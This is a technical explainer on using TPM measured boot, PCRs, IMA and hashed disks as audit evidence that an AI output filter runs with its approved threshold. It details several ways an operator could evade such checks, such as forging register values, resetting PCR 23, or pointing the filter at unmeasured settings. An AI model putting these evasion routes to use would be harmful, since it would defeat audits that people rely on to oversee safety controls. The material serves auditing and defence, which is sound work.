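# Hardware attestation as audit evidence for AI safety controls: measured boot, platform configuration registers and what they can and cannot prove

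## What an auditor wants to know and what the hardware can report

Hardware attestation lets someone check remotely which software a computer has loaded. A security chip, or a protected part of the processor, holds a record of the programs and files the computer loaded, and signs that record with a key that the computer's owner has no ordinary way to extract. The person checking can then compare the signed record with a list of approved software. Most uses are in ordinary computer security. For example, a company network can refuse a laptop whose start-up software has changed. Researchers in AI governance have taken up the method for checking what AI companies say about their own safety measures.

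The technology long predates that use. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in 1999 to specify a common security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and the Trusted Computing Group took over the work in 2003. That group published the current generation, TPM 2.0, in 2014 and still revises it. A 2026 version adds algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. eWeek's *Trusted Computing*, a short explainer from the alliance's years, noted that such hardware might show that a device had started securely but not that the programs on it were trustworthy.

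### An output filter and its threshold

Suppose the organisation that runs a set of servers (the operator) tells an auditor that an output filter is active on all of them. Each server runs a language model, and the filter sits between the model and the user. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks, and blocks the answer if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold is set in a settings file, and its approved value is 0.80. If the threshold is set to 0.99 instead, the filter blocks almost nothing, even though it is still running and its program is byte for byte the approved one.

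The auditor has screenshots of a dashboard, an export of the configuration and some logs, all produced by the operator. The screenshots show one server on one morning. The export shows the settings file that the operator keeps on record, which may not be the file the server read when it started. Any program with access to the log can write a line reading "filter enabled". This evidence can be wrong even if the operator is honest, because an update that failed on forty machines could leave the same records as one that succeeded.

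Signing the logs does not solve the problem. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, examines signed, append-only records of what an AI agent did, on whose authority and with what outcome. If someone alters the host machine to disable a safety filter, the record can still be well-formed and correctly signed, because the software that writes it is the software in doubt. Sokolov compares such a record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, in contrast to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an outside investigator opens. Cloud customers face the same difficulty with a rented machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, explains that without attestation a host could change the customer's code before loading it, or run a different program that imitates it, and the customer could not tell.

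*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for independent audits of the leading AI developers. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors accept most of what the company tells them and cannot detect intentional concealment or a gap between the documents and what staff do. Hardware attestation appears only among the methods of the highest level, which the paper calls infeasible at present. It suggests, with considerable uncertainty, that this level might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment starts soon.

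### Six claims inside one

"The filter is in force" bundles together at least six claims, and an operator could be right about some and wrong about others:

1. The hardware is genuine.
2. The server loaded the approved filter program.
3. The server loaded the approved settings, with the threshold at 0.80.
4. Program and settings stayed unchanged afterwards.
5. Users' real requests, and the answers to them, passed through the filter.
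6. The filter works, in the sense that it catches the harmful answers it is there to catch.

The evidence that hardware can supply gets weaker down this list. A signature that traces back to the manufacturer shows that the hardware is genuine, and faking that evidence would require stealing a key, attacking the chip physically or breaking the cryptography. A fingerprint of the program's bytes is also good evidence, but it depends on the software that took it. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for Keylime, a tool that checks machines through their TPMs, points out that a TPM does not ensure that the start-up log is accurate; the firmware and the bootloader have to record events accurately.

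Settings are harder to attest because someone has to arrange for the machine to record them. An ordinary start-up record covers the firmware, the bootloader and the core of the operating system. If it leaves out the filter's settings file, the server will return the same evidence whether the threshold is 0.80 or 0.99. Sokolov says that attesting a particular model version also takes extra engineering, which not every deployment has done.

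In *RFC 9334*, the general description of remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues accept that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence. The best a checker can do is shorten the time between when the evidence is produced and when it is used. Even if the state doesn't change, a server can load the right filter, keep it intact in memory, and still send users' requests to the model by another route.

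A design can narrow that last gap by putting the filter and the handling of requests into one program and attesting the whole. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for cases where a developer advertises a safety filter but skips or misconfigures it. Each answer comes with a signed document that ties it to the measured program. They simulated three kinds of cheating, and the checks caught all 10 attempts that changed a line of the filter's code, all 100 that changed a byte of the signed document, and all 100 that changed the answer.

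In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3, the content filter that Jin and colleagues attested, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. The signed proof is just as valid for the answers the filter missed. The scheme also requires the filter's code to be public, so a malicious developer can study it and look for wording that the filter misses. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

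The strength of the evidence also depends on who the operator is. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they are in use and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis in production. But that readiness applies only if the organisation running the system cooperates, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state-level operator. The count of fifteen therefore offers an auditor limited reassurance, since audits exist partly because the operator might not cooperate.

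### Hashes, signatures and the chips that use them

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same bytes always give the same hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. Changing 0.80 to 0.99 in the settings file produces a completely different hash, but so does adding a space at the end of a line, so an auditor cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the change mattered. A *measurement* is a hash that a machine takes of code or data before using it, and it identifies the bytes without indicating their quality.

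A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly this message. The check does not show whether the message is true or who holds the key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. In a certificate chain, the chip manufacturer might sign a certificate for an intermediate key, then use that key to sign one for the individual chip. The auditor needs only the manufacturer's top-level public key in advance to verify each certificate in turn, down to the one for the chip in the server.

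An operator could still save a good signed record and submit it again later. To prevent this, the checker sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number that the chip must include in what it signs. Birkholz and colleagues note that the nonce shows the signing happened after the checker chose the number, but the signed values may be much older. For example, if a server last started in March, its chip can sign the March measurements today.

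In most servers, the TPM stores and signs the measurements. It is a separate chip, or firmware acting as one, and it keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which software can add to but cannot directly overwrite. Its signed report of those registers is called a *quote*. The TPM receives only what other components send it and does not inspect the machine itself. Keylime's documentation separates the environment that measures from the environment that certifies. In the example, the server's start-up software measures and the TPM certifies, so a valid quote establishes which measurements reached the TPM. Their accuracy depends on the software that sent them.

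A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory even the operating system cannot read, and it has its own means of measuring what is loaded into it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as the prominent versions. An operator could run the filter inside a TEE, and the measurement would then come from the processor platform instead of the ordinary start-up software. In the AI-specific design in *Attestable Audits* (2025), the signed evidence includes hashes of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as well as of the code. However, language models run mostly on accelerators, not on the main processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant product because its protected environment is on the accelerator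 itself, but still concludes that attestation of AI workloads needs research before governments could rely on it.

Sokolov combined most of these parts in a small trial. A quote with the expected measurements and a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov altered the measurement that stood in for the model, the signature remained valid but the registers no longer matched the expected values. An old quote failed against a new nonce, as did a genuine quote paired with a forged account of the agent's actions. The trial used a software imitation of a TPM, so it tested the procedure but not how well a real chip resists attack.

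### Who does what

The vocabulary for the parties comes from *RFC 9334*, which the IETF published in 2023. People often refer to it as an internet standard, though formally it is an informational document. It defines roles, and these are the ones that matter for the filter:

| Role | In the example |
|---|---|
| Attester | The server with its TPM, which produces the evidence |
| Endorser | The manufacturer of the TPM, which certifies that the chip is genuine and can sign securely |
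| Reference value provider | Whoever supplies the expected measurements: the server's maker for the firmware, and probably the operator's own developers for the filter and the 0.80 settings file |
| Verifier | The person or program that compares the evidence with the expected measurements and issues a result |
| Relying party | The auditor, who decides what to conclude from that result |

Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold almost any combination of these roles, but the combination matters a great deal for an audit. If the operator also runs the verifier, and the auditor sees only the verifier's results, the auditor is relying on the operator's word that its own check passed, which is little better than the screenshot. Reference values raise the same problem less obviously. An operator that wrote the filter is the natural party to supply the expected hashes of its files,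 and it could put the 0.99 file on the approved list. The cryptography would work correctly and the check would pass, even though the server had loaded the wrong threshold.

### Attestation and assurance

Accountants use the word "attestation" for a different process, in which an independent practitioner examines a claim made by a company's management, gathers evidence, and issues a written conclusion with a stated degree of confidence. "Assurance engagement" is a safer name for this process, which takes weeks or months of people's work and ends in a professional judgement. Hardware attestation involves no judgement. In the system of Jin and colleagues, the hardware produced a signed document in about a tenth of a second, and checking it took about five thousandths of a second.

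In a looser sense, an attestation is also a company's formal statement that something is so. Brundage and colleagues list "attestations about training processes" among the material auditors receive at the lowest level of assurance, and "hardware attestation" among the methods used at the highest. The word thus covers both the operator's unverified statement and the signed record meant to replace it. In an assurance engagement about the filter, an auditor might well have both, along with interviews and test results, and would still have to decide how much each supports.

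## How a machine's start-up is recorded in platform configuration registers

A server runs several programs before the output filter starts, and any of them could change what the filter later loads. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before letting it run. The TPM then *extends* a register with the hash, which means it combines the hash with the value already there. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets out what the firmware must measure, in what order and into which register. The group wrote it for PCs, but Linux systems in general use its register layout.

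### From the first instruction to the kernel

A start-up runs roughly like this:

1. When the machine powers on or resets, the processor begins in the core root of trust for measurement (CRTM), a small piece of code that only the manufacturer has the means to change. The CRTM records its own version in PCR 0, hashes the main firmware, extends PCR 0 with that hash and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware measures the machine's configuration into PCR 1, the code on plug-in cards into PCR 2 and the settings of those cards into PCR 3.
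3. Just before it first tries to start an operating system, the firmware extends PCRs 0 to 7 with a fixed separator value, which marks a boundary in the record. It then hashes the boot loader into PCR 4, measures the disk's partition table into PCR 5 and starts the loader.
4. The boot loader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it. GRUB, a common Linux boot loader, puts the kernel's hash in PCR 9 and the options it passes to the kernel in PCR 8.

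On many machines nothing measures the CRTM before it runs. The CRTM may record a hash of itself, but an altered CRTM could record the hash of the original, so a verifier has to trust this first piece of code. Some processors reduce the problem by measuring the earliest code in hardware.

The record is useful because each program measures the next one before handing control to it. Once a malicious boot loader is running, it can send the TPM false measurements of everything that follows, such as the approved hash for a kernel it has modified. But the firmware recorded the loader's own hash before the loader ran, and the loader cannot remove it. A verifier therefore has to read the record from the start, and one unfamiliar measurement makes everything after it doubtful.

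PCR 4 covers every device the firmware tried to start from, including those that failed. In its specification, the Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to disregard code from failed attempts, because malicious code on the first device could run and then record events that make it look as though that device had failed and the machine had moved on to the second.

The chain can also end early without any attack. The specification places no requirements on boot loaders, and a loader that starts a kernel without measuring it leaves the kernel out of the record. If the firmware cannot take a measurement, it must "cap" PCRs 0 to 7 by extending each with a fixed error value, so that none of them will match what a verifier expects. If the first code cannot start the TPM, it must cut off access to the chip, or reboot or disable the machine. Otherwise later software could start the TPM and fill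 the empty registers with the measurements of a start-up that never happened.

Some machines let their owner switch measurement off in a firmware menu, and the firmware must then disable the TPM. An auditor who requests a quote from a machine with measurement switched off should receive none, which is easier to notice than false evidence.

### The extend operation

When software sends a measurement, the TPM computes the register's new value from the old one:

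PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function, usually SHA-256, and || means joining two strings end to end. The register normally starts at zero. With SHA-256 it always holds 32 bytes, however many measurements have been added.

A register's value depends on the order of its measurements, because each result goes into the next calculation. Extending with A and then B gives a different value from extending with B and then A. This order is recorded only within a single register, so the values of PCR 4 and PCR 9 do not by themselves show which changed first.

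A register also cannot be set back to an earlier value, even a known one. Apart from a reset, the only way to change it is to extend it, and restoring the earlier value that way would require a measurement that happens to hash to it. A reset returns the register to its starting value, but for the registers that cover start-up, the specification forbids resetting the TPM without resetting the whole machine. Resetting the machine sends the processor back to the CRTM and begins a new record.

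A TPM can keep parallel sets of registers, called banks, one for each hash function it supports. Firmware must extend every bank in use. If it skipped one, that bank would still be at zero when the operating system started, and later software could extend it with any values.

### A toy register, and how to cheat it

Small numbers make this easier to follow. Replace the hash function with

extend(p, m) = (7p + 3m) mod 101

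where p is the old value, m is the measurement and "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The register starts at 0. Suppose the approved firmware measures as 12, the boot loader as 45 and the kernel as 30, and that all three go into one register, though a real machine would spread them over several.

The firmware gives 7 × 0 + 3 × 12 = 36. The loader gives 7 × 36 + 3 × 45 = 387, which leaves a remainder of 84. The kernel gives 7 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 678, which leaves a remainder of 72. A verifier who expects the approved software will look for 72.

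| Start-up | Measurements in order | Register after each |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software | 12, 45, 30 | 36, 84, 72 |
| Last two swapped | 12, 30, 45 | 36, 39, 4 |
| Altered loader | 12, 51, 30 | 36, 1, 97 |
| Altered loader, chosen last event | 12, 51, 89 | 36, 1, 72 |

Swapping the last two measurements leaves the register at 4. An altered loader that measures as 51 sets the register to 1, and the approved kernel then changes it to 97. The final value shows that something earlier was wrong, even though the kernel is the approved one.

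The last row shows the cheat. The altered loader is now in control, the register is at 1, and the loader can send any number as the next measurement. To bring the register to 72, it must send a number m for which 7 × 1 + 3m leaves a remainder of 72. A little algebra, or trying all 101 possibilities, gives 89. The loader sends 89 instead of the kernel's 30, and the register reads 72, as if the approved software had started. The same method can return the register to an earlier value. From 84, an event of 18 brings it back to 36, as if the firmware had never recorded a loader.

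With SHA-256, nobody knows a better way to reach a chosen 256-bit value than trying one measurement after another, which would take around 10^77 tries. A billion machines each making a billion tries a second would need more than 10^51 years. The register's security depends on this difficulty, because a malicious loader on a real server can send false measurements as freely as the one in the toy example.

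### What each register holds

A typical TPM has 24 PCRs. The Trusted Computing Group says a few would be enough for attestation alone. The rest are mainly for *sealing*, in which the TPM releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, only while chosen registers hold chosen values. Sealing works better if things that change together share a register, so that adding a plug-in card, for example, does not change PCR 0.

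The specification leaves PCRs 8 to 15 to the operating system. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which Linux developers keep to avoid clashes, lists the programs that use them. Several entries belong to systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems.

| PCR | Contents under the firmware specification | Common Linux use | What resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CRTM version and main firmware code | As specified | Machine reset only |
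| 1 | Machine configuration | Adds hardware details that some firmware omits | Machine reset only |
| 2 | Code from plug-in cards, other firmware drivers | As specified | Machine reset only |
| 3 | Settings for the code in PCR 2 | As specified | Machine reset only |
| 4 | Boot loader and boot attempts | Also the kernel, if it starts as a firmware application | Machine reset only |
| 5 | Boot loader settings, partition table | Settings file of the systemd-boot loader | Machine reset only |
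| 6 | Manufacturer's own use | Separator only | Machine reset only |
| 7 | Secure Boot policy | Also certificates from shim, a small first-stage loader | Machine reset only |
| 8 | Operating system | GRUB commands and kernel options | Machine reset only |
| 9 | Operating system | Files GRUB reads, including the kernel; start-up file systems | Machine reset only |
| 10 | Operating system | IMA, which measures files after boot | Machine reset only |
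| 11 | Operating system | Parts of a unified kernel image; boot milestones | Machine reset only |
| 12 | Operating system | Kernel options, credentials, configuration images | Machine reset only |
| 13 | Operating system | Extension images for the start-up file system | Machine reset only |
| 14 | Operating system | Keys that the machine's owner added through shim | Machine reset only |
| 15 | Operating system | Disk encryption key, machine ID, file system identity | Machine reset only |
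| 16 | Debugging | No standard use | Any software, at any time |
| 17 | First code of a dynamic launch | Same | Trusted hardware, at a dynamic launch |
| 18–22 | Later parts of a dynamic launch | Same | A dynamic launch |
| 23 | Applications | No standard use | Any software, at any time |

The last column matters to an auditor because someone can hide a change by resetting a register while the machine is running. Suppose the operator records the hash of the output filter in PCR 23. Someone who replaces the filter can then reset the register and extend it with the approved hash, which restores its earlier value. This would not work in PCRs 0 to 15, which keep earlier entries until the machine restarts.

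The same kernel can also be recorded in different PCRs. Under GRUB, its hash goes into PCR 9. If the operator packs the kernel and its start-up files into one program, a *unified kernel image*, the hashes go into PCRs 4 and 11. An auditor who asks only for PCRs 0 to 7 might therefore get a valid quote but learn nothing about the kernel from it.

### The event log

When a register value differs from the expected one, it doesn't show what changed, so the machine also keeps an event log. Each entry holds the register number, the event type, the hash (or several, if the TPM has several banks) and some accompanying data. Entries appear in the order in which the software extended the registers.

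The verifier checks the log by replaying it. It starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend formula to each hash in turn, and compares the result with the value in the quote. In the toy example, a log of 12, 51, 30 replays to 97. If the register also holds 97, the log is correct, and the verifier can see that the loader's hash was 51 instead of the expected 45. If the operator changes the 51 in the log to 45, the replay gives 72, which does not match the register's 97.

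For this reason the log needs no protection of its own and can be stored in ordinary memory and sent unsigned. To forge it, someone would have to find a different list of measurements that produces the same register value, which is easy in the toy example but infeasible with SHA-256. Deleting the log does not help a dishonest operator much, because the auditor still has a signed register value and no log to explain it.

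The replay protects the hashes in the log but leaves much of the accompanying text unprotected. An entry for a program contains the hash of its code and a description, such as where the firmware found it. Someone could change the description without affecting the replay, so a verifier should identify programs by looking up their hashes rather than rely on the descriptions. Short items such as Secure Boot settings are safer because the log contains the data itself, which the verifier can hash and compare with the entry. The Trusted Computing Group also provides for an optional hash of the whole log, kept in the TPM's permanent memory, to reveal changes to the descriptions.

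A replay can fail without tampering. If the hardware measured the earliest code, PCR 0 can start at 4 instead of 0, and a verifier that starts from 0 will compute the wrong value. The firmware may keep measuring briefly after the operating system copies the log, and it puts those late events in a second table, which a poorly written tool might not read. The specification recommends that software running after boot write each log entry before extending the register. If a quote is taken between the two steps, the log will contain an entry that the quoted register value doesn't yet include.

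### Recording code and refusing it

Measured boot does not stop any code from running, so a server with the altered loader starts normally and can serve users until someone checks its registers. Secure Boot, a separate feature of UEFI (the standard interface between firmware and operating systems), blocks code that fails a check. The firmware keeps one list of accepted signing keys and program hashes and another of forbidden ones. Before running a driver or boot loader, it checks the program against both lists, and it will not start one that fails.

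Secure Boot alone gives an outsider no evidence, because an outsider cannot remotely distinguish a machine that passed the check from one with the check turned off. PCR 7 links Secure Boot to measured boot. The firmware must measure into this register whether Secure Boot is on, the contents of the key lists, and the list entry that approved each driver or boot loader. If the firmware allows a debugger during start-up, it must record that there too.

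PCR 7 identifies who approved the software but not exactly which program ran. The firmware records each approving entry once, however many programs rely on it, so two boot loaders signed with the same key give the same PCR 7 value, even if one is an old version with a known flaw that nobody has put on the forbidden list. This stability makes PCR 7 useful for sealing a disk key, because routine updates do not lock the owner out. An audit cannot rely on PCR 7 alone, because only PCR 4, which holds the hash of the loader itself, distinguishes the two loaders.

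Owners can usually add their own Secure Boot keys, and on many Linux systems they do so through shim, which records those keys in PCR 14. An operator with its own accepted key can sign any boot loader, and Secure Boot will accept it. The auditor can then learn from the registers that the operator approved its own software.

The two features work well together because Secure Boot blocks code that isn't signed with an accepted key, and measured boot gives the auditor a record of the code that loaded. However, Secure Boot does not check the output filter, because it checks the programs that start the operating system and the filter starts later.

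### Starting the chain late

The start-up process described so far uses a *static* root of trust, in which the chain of measurements begins at power-on and includes all firmware that runs. A server's firmware is large, comes from several suppliers and changes with updates, so the verifier must recognise many measurements.

A *dynamic* root of trust begins the chain later. On machines with Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), the running system issues a special processor instruction, and the TPM then resets PCRs 17 to 22. The processor checks and measures a small module signed by Intel, and that module measures the operating system code before letting it run. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of a widely used open-source firmware project, assigns PCRs 17 to 22 to this dynamic chain.

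Ordinary software must not be able to imitate such a launch, or it could reset PCR 17 and record any measurements there. The TPM distinguishes senders by *locality*, the range of memory addresses a command arrives through. Localities are numbered 0 to 4. Firmware, the operating system and applications normally use locality 0. Resetting PCR 17 requires locality 4, which only trusted hardware can reach. The circuits between the processor and the TPM have to block senders from localities they are not allowed to use, because the TPM itself accepts a command at any locality.

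According to the Trusted Computing Group, the two chains share only the TPM that stores and reports them. In principle, a verifier can accept the dynamic chain without recognising the boot loader or plug-in cards in the static one. However, the specification allows particular designs to make one chain depend on the other, and the owner of a TXT machine can set a launch policy that requires PCRs 0 to 7 to hold known values. A verifier relying on that policy still needs the right values for the firmware.

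### Servers with several processors

The specification assumes a machine with one TPM and one static root of trust. Large servers no longer fit that description well. A SmartNIC, for example, is a network card with its own processor and firmware. By default, the main TPM receives no measurement of the code the card starts.

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes servers with several roots of trust for measurement, each covering one part of the machine. One might measure what started on the main processor and another what started on the SmartNIC. Google recommends that each root measure the first changeable code on its processor and have its own signing key, with a certificate chain leading back to its manufacturer.

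To check such a server, Google's verifier sends every root of trust a challenge with a nonce. A management controller on the machine passes the challenges along and collects the replies. The controller needs no special trust, because any change it made to a signed reply would be detected. The verifier then compares the replies with a signed policy for that particular machine, which lists each root of trust that should be present, its hardware identity, its firmware version and the measurements expected at each stage. Google's scheduler gives a machine work only if everything matches. Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, though some may be malicious.

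The list of expected chips matters as much as the replies, because an operator could hand over a flawless quote from the main TPM and leave out the network card. In the filter example, a card with altered firmware might be able to send some requests to a different server before the main processor saw them, and nothing in PCRs 0 to 15 would look wrong. The accelerators that run the language model also have their own firmware.

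As a partial alternative, the main firmware can request measurements from the other devices using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) and extend them into its own TPM. The Trusted Computing Group currently recommends this where a device supports it, and says a later revision may require it. It acknowledges that real machines contain a mixture of devices, including some that cannot sign their measurements and some that do not support SPDM.

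## Extending the record to the safety component, its settings and the model

Measured boot usually ends with the kernel and its start-up files, before the output filter starts. Under GRUB, PCRs 0 to 9 can therefore hold the same values whether the filter's threshold is 0.80 or 0.99, and even if the server has no filter.

To extend the record, software it already covers must measure what comes next. The kernel can measure each file as programs use it. The operator can also fix the disk's contents in advance, so that the measurement of the kernel covers them, or rely on container software to report the hash of the package it started.

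### How the kernel measures files

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is the part of the Linux kernel that hashes files as programs load or read them. As the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* explains, it keeps an event log and, if the machine has a TPM, a running value over that log, usually in PCR 10. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheats in online games, describes the usual case, in which a process starts a program or loads a shared library:

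1. The kernel intercepts the request and checks it against a list of rules, the IMA policy.
2. If a rule matches, the kernel hashes the contents of the file.
3. It adds an entry to the log.
4. It extends PCR 10 with a hash of that entry, and the process carries on.

The log's first entry, `boot_aggregate`, is a hash of the start-up registers (PCRs 0 to 7, according to *TPM-Attest*). It ties the list of files to the start-up that came before it.

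In the default format, which the Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Template Management Mechanism* calls `ima-ng`, an entry contains the file's hash and its name. For the settings file it might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

`10  7c1e…  ima-ng  sha256:4a9f…  /etc/filter/settings.yaml`

The 10 is the register, 7c1e… is the hash of the entry, and 4a9f… is the hash of the file. On a recent kernel the register changes like this:

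PCR10_new = H(PCR10_old || H(file hash and file name))

The hash covers the name, so changing the name afterwards breaks the replay. Much of the descriptive text in the start-up log lacks this protection. However, the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* warns that the name is the path the kernel used to reach the file, which may be a link to a file stored elsewhere. Some kernels use an older scheme that hashes the entry with SHA-1 and pads the result with zeros to fit a SHA-256 register, so a verifier has to know which scheme the server uses.

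An entry's hash is all zeros when, for instance, one process opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing, because the contents could change during the read. IMA then extends the register with all ones, and the documentation leaves the user to decide how far to trust what follows. An auditor who finds such an entry for the settings file should treat the threshold as unmeasured.

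A start-up log may hold 50 events, while an IMA log typically has about 5,000 at boot and can grow to 100,000. At up to 300 bytes an entry, a log of 100,000 entries can take up around 30 megabytes. The verifier needs every entry to replay the log, but it can save the value from its last replay and request only the entries the server has added since.

### What the built-in rules leave out

A kernel can include IMA without measuring anything. According to *IMA Policy* in the IMA documentation, a machine started without an `ima_policy` option gets no rules from that option. In *Enabling remote attestation with IMA measurement*, Red Hat tells administrators to install and load a policy before they use a tool such as Keylime. GRUB measures the kernel's options into PCR 8, so an auditor with the start-up log can see whether `ima_policy` was among them.

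The usual built-in policy is `tcb`, named after the trusted computing base. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* (2008), it measures every program the kernel executes, every file a process maps into memory for execution, and every file opened for reading by root, the administrator account. It also measures kernel modules and firmware.

A well-run filter does not need to run as root. If it runs under an ordinary account and reads its own settings, no rule in `tcb` matches that read. The operator can then change the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 and restart the filter without changing PCR 10, provided that no root process reads the new file. The log still contains the correct hash of the program, but the auditor cannot learn the threshold from it.

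| Item | Recorded under `tcb`? |
|---|---|
| Filter as a compiled program | Yes |
| Shared libraries that the filter loads | Yes |
| Filter as a script, started directly | Yes, along with its interpreter |
| Same script, passed to an interpreter by an ordinary account | Interpreter only |
| Settings file read by root | Yes |
| Settings file read by an ordinary account | No |
| Threshold given in an environment variable | No |
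| Model weights read by an ordinary account | No |

Some of these gaps close by accident. A backup program running as root might read the settings file, which would add it to the log. Many containers run their programs as root, in which case `tcb` may well cover the settings. An auditor has to find out which account the filter uses before drawing any conclusion from a missing entry.

The built-in rules also exclude tmpfs, a file system that exists only in memory. In the version in the IMA documentation, this exclusion comes before all the other rules, so a program copied to tmpfs and started from there leaves no entry. Zohar (2024) explained in *ima*, a message to other kernel developers, that the exclusion was meant only for the temporary file system used early in start-up, after which a custom policy should take over. Zohar proposed limiting the exclusion to ordinary file reads, so that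 IMA would measure programs started from memory. A server may have either version, depending on its kernel.

### Scripts and interpreters

The rows about scripts matter for AI systems because so much of their software is written in Python. When someone starts a script directly, the kernel opens the script, finds the interpreter's name in the first line, and measures both. When someone types `python filter.py`, the kernel executes Python, which then reads `filter.py` like any other file. Users on the Linux-integrity mailing list reported this as a practical problem because they could attest only the interpreter in the second case. A log could therefore include an approved copy of Python without recording the filter.

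Linux developers have since added a partial remedy. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* explains that an interpreter can now request a check, before it runs a script, of whether the kernel would allow that file to execute. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'AT_EXECVE_CHECK-v6.14-rc1'* includes a change that lets IMA measure the script when the interpreter makes this request. However, an older or modified copy of Python could run the script without requesting the check. A comment in the patch, *ima*, notes that enforcement is also up to the interpreter, whereas elsewhere the kernel enforces the check.

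### A rule for the settings file

The operator can replace the built-in rules with a custom policy, normally in the file `/etc/ima/ima-policy`. IMA rules select files by the account that reads them, the file's owner, the file system, or a label from a security system such as SELinux. They cannot select files by path, so the operator cannot write a rule that names `/etc/filter/settings.yaml`.

If the filter runs under its own account, number 990, this rule would cover its settings:

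`measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=990`

It records every file the account opens for reading, so it still captures the settings if someone starts the filter with a different settings file. But it also records caches, logs and anything else the filter reads. The IMA documentation advises against measuring files that change often, because measuring them slows the machine and enlarges the measurement log, and there is no approved hash to compare them with.

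A rule based on a label avoids cluttering the log, since only the labelled settings file triggers it. But an operator could leave the approved file in place, have another process read it, and point the filter at an unlabelled copy containing the value 0.99. The log would still show the approved settings, because a default entry identifies the file but not the program that opened it. I expect a rule based on a dedicated account that reads few files would serve an audit better than one based on a label, even though the log would be longer.

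The auditor also has to check the policy. The `tcb` rules in the IMA documentation include one that measures a new policy file when the kernel loads it, which gives the auditor a hash to compare with the agreed rules. The auditor must also confirm that an entry for the settings file exists, because a verifier that only looks for bad hashes will pass a server whose rule never triggered a measurement.

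With the rule in place, a change to 0.99 produces a new entry the next time the filter opens the file. But IMA records a given version of a file only once between restarts, a limitation users raised on the same mailing list. Suppose the filter reads 0.99 on Monday, 0.80 on Tuesday and 0.99 again on Wednesday. The log gains entries on Monday and Tuesday but not on Wednesday, so an auditor who takes the latest entry as the current setting would wrongly conclude that it is 0.80. Rejecting the server for any unapproved hash since the last restart would catch the 0.99 setting, but it would also fail an operator who made an honest mistake on Monday and corrected it.

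IMA can block access to files as well as record them. Under an *appraisal* rule, the kernel checks a file against a hash or signature stored alongside it and denies access if they don't match. This would stop the filter from reading a settings file that someone had altered without the signing key. Like Secure Boot, appraisal does little against an operator who holds the key.

*PDRIMA* (2025) surveys several attempts to extend IMA, including USIM, which measures text files that IMA does not cover, and versions that keep separate logs and registers for containers. All of them still depend on a kernel that works correctly. *PRA-TLS* (2026) reports that, in experiments, Ruffin and colleagues found false alarms after unexpected system updates and five vulnerabilities that let an attacker evade detection by IMA.

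### A signed kernel image and a hash-checked disk

Measuring the whole disk removes the need to choose which files to list. Linux can do this with dm-verity, a kernel feature for read-only disks. It divides the disk into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until a single root hash is left.

A 100-gigabyte disk has about 24 million blocks. At 32 bytes each, 128 SHA-256 hashes fit in a block. The layers of hashes take up about 191,000 blocks, 1,500 blocks, 12 blocks and one block, whose hash is the root. To check one block of data, the kernel computes at most five hashes, one of the block itself and one of a block from each of the four layers. It checks blocks as programs read them, so the server can start without reading all 100 gigabytes first. A block that doesn't match produces a read error.

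The root hash has to reach the kernel in a form that an auditor can check. The operator can put it among the kernel options inside a signed unified kernel image, which the server records in PCRs 4 and 11. If the settings file is on the checked disk, changing 0.80 to 0.99 changes the hash of a block, and therefore the root hash, the image and both registers. This requires no IMA rule and works whichever account reads the file and whether or not the filter is a script.

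When the settings are on the hashed disk, every change to a threshold requires a new disk, a new image and a restart. An operator that adjusts the filter weekly may prefer to keep the settings elsewhere, but then the disk's hash doesn't cover them. Nor does it cover a threshold that the filter fetches over the network. An auditor therefore needs to know where the filter reads its settings from and, if there are several places, in what order it checks them.

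The two methods can also support each other. IMA has a rule for "critical data", and the kernel documentation page *dm ima* describes how the kernel uses IMA's log to record the tables that define its mapped disks. An auditor could use those entries to see whether someone had set up another mapped disk after start-up.

### Container image digests

Many operators would package the filter as a container image, which bundles a program with the files it needs. A document called a manifest lists the image's layers and their hashes. The hash of the manifest, called the image digest, identifies the whole image. If the settings file is inside the image, changing the threshold changes the digest.

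Operators often keep settings outside the image so they can use the same image for testing and for real traffic. The container software then adds a settings file or an environment variable when it starts the container, so the image's digest is the same whether a setting is 0.80 or 0.99.

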